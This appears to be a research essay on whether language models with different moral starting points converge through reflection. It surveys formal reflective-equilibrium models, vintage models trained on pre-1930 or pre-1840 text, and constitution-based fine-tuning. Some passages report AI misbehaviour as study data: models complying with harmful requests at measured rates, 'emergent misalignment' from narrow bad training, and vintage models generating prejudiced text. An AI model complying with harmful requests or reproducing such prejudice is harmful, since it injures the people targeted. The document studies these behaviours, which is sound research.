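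Anna and Ben start with no disagreements, and one person could hold all their initial judgments without contradiction. They end up contradicting each other on four of the seven claims. If yes counts as 1, no as 0 and no view as 0.5, the distance between them rises from 2/7 to 5/7, so their convergence is negative.

Clara begins with claims 3 to 7, which together look a lot like common sense. Neither principle has an advantage for her, so the procedure breaks the tie at random, and she may end up with either Ben's views or Anna's. If she ends up with Anna's, she will conclude that she should keep her lunch date and leave the injured stranger by the road. A real person would more likely give up the principle than accept that conclusion. The formal model can't represent this well because it treats all commitments as equally firm, a simplification that Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge. The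 weights also strongly favour simple theories, and a heavier weight on faithfulness would make the people in the model more reluctant to give up their initial commitments.

Other starting points do come together. Someone who holds claim 2 as well as Anna's three judgments has contradictory views, so she gives up claim 2 and ends up exactly where Anna does. Someone who starts with Anna's judgments, rejects claim 6 and accepts claim 7 also ends up there. The possible views are like a landscape with several valleys, where reflection brings people together at the bottom if they start in the same valley and moves them apart if they don't.

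Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of views. They don't prove that different starting points lead to the same views. When they ran the procedure from 500 random starting points, 95% of the runs ended in a state with the best possible score for that starting point.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran further simulations with this formal model and three variants over a broad range of weights and starting commitments, to see how much the results depend on them. Reflection didn't lead to a unique end point, but it did increase agreement.

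*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) sets out a common reply to the problem of several equilibria, which is that we can compare them as we compare scientific theories, by their simplicity, scope and fit with the facts. This would often help, but it may not decide between Anna and Ben, who each have one principle and a perfect score. Facts about the world might favour one of them, but only if both accept those facts and agree on how they bear on ethics.

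Partial agreement may be easier to reach. John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could each accept the same principles of political justice for their own reasons. Lohse (2024) used simulations to study when this might happen, but treats the results as a benchmark rather than a final answer because the simulations are highly idealised. Researchers could look for the same pattern in AIs, which might agree that slavery is wrong without agreeing why.

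### Ten people reflecting alone

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people who follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium perfectly may still end up disagreeing because they had different starting points. Folke Tersman has more recently asked when individuals' equilibria should converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) that people can end up with different views even when they start from the same place.

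In their simulation, a case is a string of yes-or-no answers. For deception, the questions might be whether someone said something false, meant to mislead, gained by it and caused the victim a loss. A lie that benefits the liar but causes the victim no loss is then YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers any case in which the share of answers that differ from the central case is at most the tolerance. A rule for wrongful deception centred on YYYN with a tolerance of 0.25 therefore also covers any case that differs from YYYN in one answer.

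Suppose someone with this rule considers NYYY, in which a person misleads with a true remark and gains at the victim's expense. It seems wrong to her, but her rule doesn't cover it because it differs from her central case in two answers. She can ignore the intuition, put the case off, widen the tolerance or choose a new central case. If she chooses a new central case, either NYYN or YYYY would bring NYYY under her rule, and both are equally close to her old one. But the two new rules give different verdicts on 6 of the 16 possible cases, including a misleading but true remark from which nobody gains or loses.

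Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten simulated people, each reflecting alone. When the ten began with different rules, they usually ended with close to ten different equilibria. Groups that began with one shared rule converged more, but they still tended to split, and they split more when more of the cases came with intuitions. Each conflict between a rule and an intuition forces a choice, and the effects of these choices accumulate.

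The ten agreed fully only when they shared their starting rule, the order in which they considered the cases, the proportion of cases with intuitions, their usual way of resolving conflicts, and their ranking of which features mattered most. Even then, agreement wasn't certain. Intuitions that clustered around one key feature helped only when the ten had few intuitions.

These results are strong evidence against expecting identical end points, but they are weaker evidence about whether reflection brings people closer together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different equilibria remain, so two people who disagree about one case in a thousand are counted as having two different equilibria, just as if they disagreed about everything. The ten could have moved much closer together without the count falling. The simulated people also never reconsider a case once they have judged it. The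 researchers chose this rule to guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it makes accidental early judgments permanent, which probably keeps people apart.

The simulation suggests that disagreement in an experiment with AIs might not come from differences in their values. Two copies of the same model might reach different conclusions merely because they considered the hard cases in a different order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared their conclusions with each other would agree much sooner, but if the AIs did this, their agreement would be weaker evidence of convergence because they would not have reached it independently.

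### Can a model's starting answers wash out?

A language model can also reflect without separate principles, by adjusting its answers to many questions until they fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use this idea to explain how models can become more accurate without outside feedback, and they connect it to reflective equilibrium. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability of the whole set:

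coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

The probabilities come from a prior, which is usually a pretrained model. In an example about sauces for burgers and fries, the prior gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.3. The other four pairs combine mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is therefore more probable than mayonnaise on the burger, at 0.35 against 0.3, and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on the fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent set of answers.

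To find coherent answers, the method picks a question at random, has the model answer it again given all its other current answers, and repeats this many times. Qiu and colleagues show that in the long run, the probability of ending with any given set of answers doesn't depend on the model's starting answers. They note that this is a standard result about the sampling method. At first sight it looks like the proof of convergence that the formal models of reflective equilibrium lack.

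However, the result requires that the model can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time. In the sauce example it can't. A model that starts with mayonnaise on both will never change its answers, because its prior gives no probability to mayonnaise on only one of them. If the prior instead gave each mixed pair a probability of one in a thousand, the model could change its answers, but only about once in 150 attempts. The starting answers would eventually stop affecting the outcome, though perhaps long after the experiment had ended. Qiu and colleagues warn that the process can be slow, especially when it strongly favours the most coherent answers.

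The result also assumes one fixed prior. Suppose another model had learned from text in which mustard with ketchup was the most common pair. If both models searched for the most coherent answers, they would settle on different pairs, and neither would have made a mistake. Similarly, a model trained on old texts might rate a husband's authority, a father's authority and the exclusion of women from the professions as highly coherent, because its texts so often defend them together.

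Another theorem in the paper, on accuracy, compares methods that penalise sets of answers to which the prior gives a low probability. Among these, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior that most closely matches the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues say this doesn't prove that coherence beats other methods in practice. In one of their tests, a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but those problems have an answer key. For moral questions, the nearest thing to a source of answers is what people have written, and the theorem doesn't show whether those people were right.

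Whether to expect agreement therefore depends heavily on how a researcher creates the starting points. If she only gives one model different opening answers, enough reflection of this kind should erase the differences, and the resulting agreement would be evidence about the model's prior. If she trains models with different priors, the theorem gives her no reason to expect agreement.

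## Can different training texts give models different moral starting points?

Different training texts can give models different moral starting points, at least on questions where public opinion has changed a lot since 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie, a model trained on old text, and a current model twelve moral questions, and the two gave opposite answers to ten. It is harder to show that no modern text has slipped into the training data of a model like talkie, and harder still to get such a model to reason well enough to reflect.

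### Why train a model from scratch?

An experimenter who wants models with different priors can pretrain each one from scratch on its own texts. This is the strongest form of diversification, because the models have no earlier training to influence them. Training a finished modern model further on old texts takes less compute.

*ProgressGym* used the cheaper method. Its team took copies of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and trained each one further on the texts of one century to make the 18 historical models. To compare them, the team assembled 5,104 questions and reduced each model's answers to 19 numbers, such as how likely the model is to keep one moral rule when that means breaking another.

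But Llama 3 had already been trained on modern web text. If the copy trained further on sixteenth-century text condemned slavery after reflection, it might be repeating a view from that earlier training rather than reaching it by reasoning. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites an argument by Ted Underwood and colleagues that neither instructions nor further training removes this kind of anachronism.

Several teams have since built vintage models large enough to be useful. These models are trained only on text written before a chosen date, so they can't recall modern views unless modern text got into the training data by mistake.

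### How do researchers build a vintage model?

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Source of its conversational training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 | Old reference works, then ratings by a modern model |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 | Old passages as answers, with newly written questions |
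| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English | 1900 | Answers written by modern models |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese | 1840 | None |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 | None |

The first step is to collect the text. Levine and colleagues could use anything published before 1931, because its US copyright has expired. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text from Harvard Library's scanned books. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) relied mainly on Polish newspapers and magazines.

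Dating the text is often harder than finding it. Liu first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, were therefore classified as a work from the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The corpus effectively stopped at 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model trained on it a list of reign names running up to 1840, the model continued with the next reign name.

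For the second attempt, Liu had a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sort the books by date using their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its own writing entered the corpus. Liu then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reign names, publishers or modern scholars.

The catalogue dates for Kocur's Polish texts were unreliable. The name Hitler appeared in 331 documents supposedly from 1918 or earlier. Filtering out documents that contain forbidden words can also remove genuine old text. "Stalin" was already a surname in the press of 1914, and one encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289.

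Pretraining itself can take little time or money. Liu trained Lüshi-1840 in 21 hours on a single chip, and Kocur trained three sizes of Wieszcz-XIX for about $104 in total. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's vocabulary of word fragments from the old texts, because an existing one would have contained modern words.

### How can researchers tell whether later text leaked in?

The usual test measures how much a text surprises the model. A language model gives every piece of text a probability, and a less probable text is more surprising. The score is:

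bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. A model that gives an 80-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰ scores 1 bit per byte, and one that gives it 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ scores 2. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models fairly even if they split words differently.

Levine and colleagues ran this test on talkie with dated events from the *New York Times*. Luo and colleagues ran it on several models with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Measured surprise began to rise around the vintage models' cutoff dates and remained higher for later events, while it stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model.

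Later events might be harder for any model to predict, so a comparison with a modern model is essential. Kocur compared words from the period with words that came into use after 1918, each in its own sentence. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model scored 0.89 bits per byte on the old words and 3.95 on the new ones (lower is better). Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.39 and 1.26. A difference in general quality can't explain this, because Wieszcz-XIX did better than Bielik on the old words and worse on the new ones. Kocur had used some of the new words to filter the corpus, which could have made the test too easy, but the result was much the same for words not used in the filter, such as "penicillin" and "radar".

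However, the test shows only whether a model was trained on text about the things in the test. Liu demonstrated this by training two small models on the same corpus, with court records and other books from after 1820 added for one of them. The additions increased the text by less than 3%. The two models' surprise scores were about equal for events up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records began. The test might have missed a leak on another subject.

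Liu also tested a modern Chinese model that had been further trained on an eighteenth-century collection. That model's surprise also rose from the 1820s, though less steeply than Lüshi-1840's. So a rising curve doesn't prove that a model was trained without modern text.

Lüshi-1840 still contains some later material. A search using words the cleaning rules hadn't used found at least four books probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the model would have revealed this material.

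Asking a model about events after its cutoff catches some leaks. Luo and colleagues asked each model about the events in their list. Under lenient marking, talkie's chat version gave correct information about 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and one version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6%. But talkie recalled only 53% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM only 20%. Because these models fail to recall much of their training text, failure to recall an event is weak evidence that the text didn't mention it.

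One of TypewriterLM's leaks concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced it to a long-running publication that the library catalogue had dated by its first volume. This leak matters more for the experiment than one about radar would, because the text probably contained modern moral views along with the facts.

Later values can also leak into the training text without later facts. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may miss social values from after 1913. A 1975 essay on the equality of the sexes could pass every filter if it named no recent people, laws or inventions. The amount of later text is probably small. Kocur estimates that later text from one of the Polish corpus's two sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, and the other source may add more. That is unlikely to change a model's immediate answer to a direct question. It might matter more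 after reflection, since a model that looks for objections to its own view could draw them from a handful of modern pages in its training text.

### How different are the models' moral views?

Yakura and colleagues wanted to know whether talking to talkie would change people's ideas about the past. (It did: people who had talked to it came away with a lower opinion of how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago.) To prepare the conversations, they turned questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences and had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete them with a verdict and a reason. The twelve sentences covered:

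- paid work for married women whose husbands could support them, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- capital punishment, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying guns

They sampled 25 answers to each sentence from each model and generally used the side the model took most often. One of Talkie's answers was that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful" because racial differences get in the way of harmony. Another was that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable because it stops the child from doing worse.

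The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences. That is a large difference, but it overstates how much they differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics. Four of the sentences came from a shortlist of questions on which American opinion had changed a great deal. The models would presumably agree about murder or theft. Talkie also answered both ways about euthanasia and spanking.

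In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so Yakura and colleagues made it choose one. Some of its positions may therefore be weaker than they look. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and in how its makers trained it, so the comparison can't show that the training text alone caused the disagreement. Talkie's modern twin would be a much fairer comparison, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it in future work.

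They also compared talkie's answers with public opinion on the eight questions that came from Gallup polls. Talkie agreed with the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. This is a poor match, though the polls date from 1936 or later and one of them asked about abortion in a specific case. Talkie learned from published writers, whose views may have differed from most people's. This is a serious flaw for a historian, but it matters much less for the convergence experiment, because the models need different starting points, and those don't have to be typical of anyone who lived in 1930.

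The Polish evidence is about prejudice. Kocur gave the largest Wieszcz-XIX model the openings of texts that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group, and collected 2,577 continuations. Of these, 320 (about 12%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged 3 to be prejudiced, which suggests a rate of about 1% across all the continuations, with a wide margin of error. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the time, a smaller version of the model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

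Kocur also had five modern language models judge the continuations for prejudice. The strictest found 6.3 times as much prejudice as the most lenient, so Kocur used only the human judgments. Researchers who use a modern model to score other models' moral starting points could also get results that depend on which judge they choose.

For Lüshi-1840, Liu reports that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, many of them offensive today, but doesn't report how often. A prejudiced continuation is also not quite a moral judgment, because a model that has never learned to converse continues a newspaper column in the same style, much as an actor can speak a villain's lines. These results show that training on old texts makes a model likely to produce certain views, but they don't allow a direct comparison of the Polish and Chinese models with talkie.

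### Would separate cultures give more independent starting points?

Talkie and its modern twin were trained on texts from different centuries of the same tradition, so a common source could easily explain any agreement between them. Families of models with training cutoffs a few decades apart have the same weakness. One example is Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues mention and whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946.

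Models trained on texts from separate cultures would be better. The most promising pair is probably a Chinese model like Lüshi-1840 and an English one whose training text also ends around 1840, which would be close to what Evans proposed. But even these would share some sources. The Buddhist and Daoist canons made up about 13% of the text Liu selected, before duplicates were removed, and the corpus includes translated scripture, so some of its moral teaching came from outside China.

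The Polish corpus overlaps more with the English ones. It includes 2,714 carefully transcribed works, mostly literature, of which 696 are translations. These translations make up a quarter of the works but only 0.31% of the whole corpus, which is mostly newspapers and magazines. That share probably understates the overlap, because a Polish newspaper of 1890 would have discussed foreign politics, and its writers would have known the Bible and the Greek and Roman classics as well as English writers did. Luo and colleagues even used dialogues by Lucian, a second-century Greek satirist, to teach TypewriterLM to converse.

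Some models have also learned from a single modern language. Goldfish, a project that Liu cites, offers such models for 350 languages, and Kocur used papuGaPT2, a small model pretrained from scratch on Polish. The stronger Polish model, Bielik, is less suitable because it began as Qwen2.5, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was then trained further on Polish.

Models trained on different languages may still learn similar outlooks. The Goldfish model for classical Chinese learned almost entirely from the Wikipedia edition in that language, which was written by people alive today. On Liu's test, text about events after 1840 was no harder for it to predict than text about earlier events, relative to a general modern model. Modern texts in different languages also share news stories, films, textbooks and much translated material. The sources here don't measure how much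 of this is in each corpus, so a researcher would have to check the texts before treating the models as independent.

Language also complicates the questions. An experimenter asking Lüshi-1840 about a wife's duty to obey would have to write in classical Chinese, and the word chosen for "duty" could influence the answer. The model scored 34% on an exam about ancient Chinese with questions written in modern Chinese, where guessing would give 25%.

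### Can vintage models reason well enough to reflect?

An earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. Talkie has 20 and the largest Wieszcz-XIX model has 19, but TypewriterLM has only about 7, and Lüshi-1840 has little more than one character per parameter. Training on the same text again helps, but in Kocur's tests a second pass through the corpus improved prediction only about half as much as moving to a model two or three times larger. A larger model would need more text, and Kocur had already used all the Polish text from the period in the Internet Archive, though the Polish national library has more.

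The models' scores reflect this shortage. Luo and colleagues gave several models HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which random guessing scores 25%. They also rewrote some of the questions in the language of the 1800s, for example changing baking cookies to baking biscuits at the hearth.

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32% | 36% |
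| TypewriterLM | 36% | 40% |
| talkie | 50% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66% | 54% |

Part of the gap therefore came from language. On the rewritten questions, talkie came close to Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-4B is small by modern standards and has a third of talkie's parameters.

Reflection requires much more than common sense. When Yakura and colleagues instructed talkie to avoid circular reasoning, its answers repeated words from the instruction and were still circular. They had to reword the unfinished sentence to get a verdict and a separate reason. In a passage about Jews in Galicia, the largest Wieszcz-XIX model put the number from abroad at 700,000 and, three lines away, the number in the whole province at 82,000. A model that contradicts itself like this is unlikely to detect a conflict between two of its moral principles. The Polish and Chinese models can also process only about a thousand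 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for an argument.

Talkie may at least have something to reflect on. People who talked to it often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but not when it judged particular groups. Conflicts like this move people towards reflective equilibrium. But talkie did not find the conflict itself in these conversations, and a reflector in the experiment would have to find it without help.

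A weak model can make either result misleading. If talkie's reflection is so confused that its ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, it will seem to converge with its twin even though reasoning didn't cause the change. If its ratings don't move, it may not have understood the objections.

One compromise would be to add modern text that has little to do with ethics, such as mathematics, in the hope of improving the model's reasoning without changing its values. The experimenter would then need to check that this had not changed the moral answers the model gives before reflection. Adding a broader range of modern text would probably help the model more, but it would also bring back the views that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

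### Who teaches a vintage model to converse?

Modern models influenced the conversational training of every vintage model in the table that has had any. The influence is most direct for GPT-1900, which learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. Claude's ratings shaped talkie's replies. *ProgressGym* used GPT-4 to help choose conversations that were supposed to be free of moral preferences and not tied to any particular period, but GPT-4 judges neutrality by modern standards.

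Luo and colleagues took the most care, allowing an answer into TypewriterLM's conversational training only if its words appeared in a particular passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people checked them. They then trained TypewriterLM's base model to write questions, which produced about 288,000 more question-and-answer pairs.

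But a modern model still graded the pairs and decided which to keep, so modern preferences could shape the training data even if every word of the answers was old. For example, if the grader scored passages higher when they sounded kind and reasonable, TypewriterLM would have learned to converse from the 1913-era passages that present-day readers like best. Luo and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

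Strict rules may also make a model less helpful. A modern model compared answers to 376 ordinary requests and chose TypewriterLM's over GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time, even though TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters. The judge may have favoured GPT-1900 partly because GPT-1900 had learned from answers like the judge's own.

Lüshi-1840 and Wieszcz-XIX avoid the problem because they have had no conversational training, but an experimenter can't simply ask them to reconsider a view. The effect of the later training is easier to measure in models that have both a base and a chat version, such as talkie and TypewriterLM. The experimenter could give both versions unfinished sentences like those of Yakura and colleagues, which a model can complete without following an instruction. If the chat version's verdicts were closer than the base version's to those of a modern model, learning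 to converse would have moved the starting point before any reflection began.

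## Can constitutions and cultural fine-tuning give models different values?

A developer can give copies of one model clearly different moral outlooks with a few hours of training on a single chip, at least judging by the general moral statements each copy endorses. This is far less work than pretraining on separate texts, and it avoids the poor reasoning of the vintage models because the developer can start from any capable model. The drawback is that the copies still share almost everything else.

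### How does a constitution enter post-training?

Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional training in 2022. The developer collects prompts that tend to draw harmful answers from a model. A model drafts an answer to each prompt, criticises the draft in light of the constitution, and rewrites it. After a few rounds, the developer pairs the original prompt with the last rewrite and trains the model on many such pairs. The model then learns to give the improved kind of answer on its first attempt, without being shown the constitution. The developer can then train the model further using the AI ratings that Shulman describes.

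In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. One model drafted a list of more than 35 suggestions, and a second model rewrote it as a refusal under each of four different constitutions. The reason given in the consequentialist version was that the whole team would suffer, while in the deontological version it was that this would use a person merely as a means. Someone who looked only at what the models refuse would think all four had the same values.

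### Four constitutions for one model

Del Pinal and colleagues wanted to know whether a constitution gives a model a distinct moral character or only makes it safer. They began with Mistral 7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it to be helpful and nothing else. This "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests. They then trained copies of it under four constitutions:

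- Consequentialism: the right act is the one with the best results.
- Deontology: some acts are wrong whatever their results.
- Virtue ethics: an agent should act with good judgment and excellence of character.
- Subordination: humans set the goals, and the AI's good consists in serving humanity. (The text adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave".)

Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. There were three copies for each constitution, twelve models in total. The harmful requests were of many kinds for one copy, only for help with harassment for another, and only for help with illegal acts for the third.

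The narrow training sets test how far training generalizes. Earlier work on "emergent misalignment" had found that training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Del Pinal and colleagues looked for and found the reverse effect, in which narrow training in good behavior can improve a model's behavior in general. The table gives the share of the 240 requests that each model answered harmfully.

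| Constitution | Many kinds of request | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontology | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialism | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The training also affected answers on subjects that the researchers had deliberately left out of the examples. The deontological copy trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, compared with 90.7% for the helpful-only model. Training on harassment had less effect on answers about chemical and biological weapons, where the four copies still gave harmful answers 32% to 44% of the time.

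All of this is compatible with four copies of the same well-behaved assistant. So Del Pinal and colleagues also put 360 moral statements to each model and asked whether it would say them. One was "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply agreed with the moral outlook in question, disagreed with it, or did neither. These are the rates of agreement for the copies trained on many kinds of request:

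| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only (before) | 61% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| Consequentialist | 82% | 13% | 72% | 43% |
| Deontological | 16% | 63% | 80% | 53% |
| Virtue ethics | 59% | 69% | 90% | 45% |
| Subordinate | 25% | 30% | 42% | 33% |

The consequentialist and deontological copies do differ. With 100 statements in most categories, chance could easily produce a gap of a few points, but not gaps of 50 and 66. The deontological copy stood out because it agreed with fewer utilitarian statements after training, while its agreement with deontological statements did not rise. Agreement with deontological statements did rise in its two narrowly trained counterparts, to 96% and 94%.

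The other two constitutions would be less useful for creating varied starting points. The virtue-ethics copy hardly differed from the helpful-only model, which already endorsed nearly every statement about virtue. The subordinate copy mostly hedged, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with 58% to 73% of the statements in each category. A hedge looks like a rating of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the copy gave firmer answers after reflection, it would seem to have changed its views when it might only have stopped hedging.

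Del Pinal and colleagues sum up each model's character in a number they call its constitutional voice:

voice = change in agreement with the model's own outlook − average change for the other three outlooks

In the consequentialist copy, agreement with utilitarian statements rose by 21 points, and agreement with the other three kinds fell by 50, 21 and 13.3, an average of 28.1. Adding the rise to the average fall gives a voice score of about 49. The deontological copy scores about 20 and the virtue-ethics copy about zero. The subordinate copy scores 17, even though its agreement with deference fell by 23 points, because its agreement with the other kinds fell further on average. A researcher who relied on this score alone would think the subordinate training had worked better than it did.

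### Did the models learn values or vocabulary?

The training examples make the jump from refusing to harass people to endorsing a moral theory less surprising. One rewrite under the deontological constitution includes the claim that the rightness of our actions "does not depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes", which is close to a test statement. A model trained on hundreds of such answers could learn the language of a theory without being disposed to follow it.

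Testing whether the consequentialist and deontological copies have different values requires cases in which different choices are right under the two theories, such as whether to kill one person to save five. The 240 harmful requests can't reveal a difference, because refusing them is right under every reasonable theory. I would call the copies two moral starting points only if the consequentialist one accepted at least some sacrifices that the deontological one rejected.

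The scoring also mixes conclusions with reasons. One consequentialist copy said yes, it should develop virtues like courage and patience, because they lead to good outcomes. Claude marked this as not agreeing with virtue ethics. That makes sense for detecting a theory, but an experiment on convergence should record verdicts and reasons separately. Otherwise, two models that accept the same conduct could appear to disagree strongly.

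Another problem is that these constitutions differ about reflection itself. Under the virtue-ethics constitution, the AI should evaluate every instruction and keep refining its judgment, while under the subordinate one, it "shall not attempt to determine the final ends of action". If an experimenter asks the subordinate copy to reconsider whether humans should always set its goals, it may keep its view just because it is following its constitution, or change it just because it took the request as an order.

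Some of the agreement between the models might come from the constitutions themselves. The consequentialist constitution lets an agent follow rules whose general acceptance has the best results, and the deontological one allows exceptions to its rules in catastrophes, so the two models could converge by relying on clauses their designers wrote. An experimenter could remove these clauses, but the constitutions would then be cruder than the theories most philosophers defend.

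### Should developers write a thousand constitutions?

Each leading AI company now has one constitution, or model spec. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each should instead create many kinds of AI from many constitutions with different moral values. According to the paper, this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, unlock emergent value, and avoid value lock-in.

If a lab trains all its AIs on one constitution, they will all share any serious moral mistake in it, whereas a mistake in one constitution among many affects only some of them. But using many constitutions doesn't protect against mistakes in the training. If Anyone Builds It's *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the danger of human extinction from AI, concedes that if we knew how to make one in ten AIs good, making many different ones might win us a tenth of the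 universe. It is doubtful that we know how. If a training method can't properly instil any constitution, using more constitutions won't help.

Using different constitutions may also make some models less safe. In the four-constitution study, the subordinate copy gave harmful answers more than three times as often as the virtue-ethics copy. A lab that diversified would probably find that some of its models were less safe than others, and would have to decide whether variety was worth releasing them. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) favours variety among AIs but concedes that it requires more monitoring and auditing than uniformity, and that only evidence can show whether the benefits are worth it.

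Political legitimacy has the best empirical support of the four reasons, because people want different things from AI. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) had 1,649 people in the United States make trade-offs among safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and gave the same test to 23 frontier models. Each value had a group of participants who prioritized it, and the largest group contained under a third of participants. The models covered this range of preferences badly. On average, a choice between two hypothetical models, one that puts honesty first and one that puts autonomy first, would leave a 47% smaller gap between what people wanted and what was available than a choice among all 23 real models.

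The twenty-three models varied less in the ways that mattered than two models designed to differ. The convergence experiment could have the same problem, even with a thousand constitutions, if one team wrote them all.

Public participation might help with writing constitutions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles that members of the public supplied. Compared with a model trained on the developer's own principles, it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. The two models' answers on contentious topics also seemed to reflect their different constitutions. Still, someone has to decide which constitutions are unacceptable. A lab should reject a constitution that favours slavery, even if it accepts a thousand others, but in doing so it makes a moral choice on everyone's behalf.

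I take "emergent value" in the paper to mean benefits that come from the whole collection of AIs rather than from any one of them. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* that large, diverse groups usually make the most intellectual progress, and that we should expect the same of AI. *the value of moral diversity*, a forum post about people in power, adds that moral diversity makes moral trade possible, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it. These benefits depend on the AIs interacting, but in the convergence experiment they have to reflect separately, so anything a diverse group could discover by arguing would be lost.

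The worry about lock-in is that the values in one widely used constitution could become permanent before anyone finds out what is wrong with them. A policy to prevent this would keep models' values diverse. The experiment also starts with diverse values, but it does so to see whether the differences disappear through moral reflection.

### Are cheaper methods good enough?

Asking one model the same question in different languages takes even less effort. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether a model answering in Arabic, for example, draws on the values of Arabic texts. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 generation, and questions from two large international surveys, which ask how far acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).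 They asked each question ten times in each language, averaged the answers, and combined the averages for the languages spoken in each country into a country score. Then they compared the distances between these scores with the distances between real populations.

The language did make a difference. But the answers matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries, and the gap between Western, rich, democratic countries and the rest was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. The pattern also depended on the subject:

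- On cheating and bribery, the model condemned almost everything in every language.
- On abortion, homosexuality, divorce and similar matters, its answers clustered around those typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

Switching languages is therefore a poor way to create different starting points. On bribery there would be almost no disagreement for reflection to resolve, and on abortion much of the human disagreement would already be missing. Differences between languages also aren't always cultural. The clusters of similar answers didn't clearly follow language families, and, as with Lüshi-1840, the wording of a translated question could affect the answers. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

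An experimenter can assign a persona just as quickly, by telling the model to answer as, say, a Confucian magistrate or a Quaker farmer. But when asked to reflect, the model may predict what such a magistrate would say after reflection instead of doing the reflection itself. If it predicts that he would be stubborn, its views won't change, however good the arguments against them are. The model also drops the persona once the instruction is removed.

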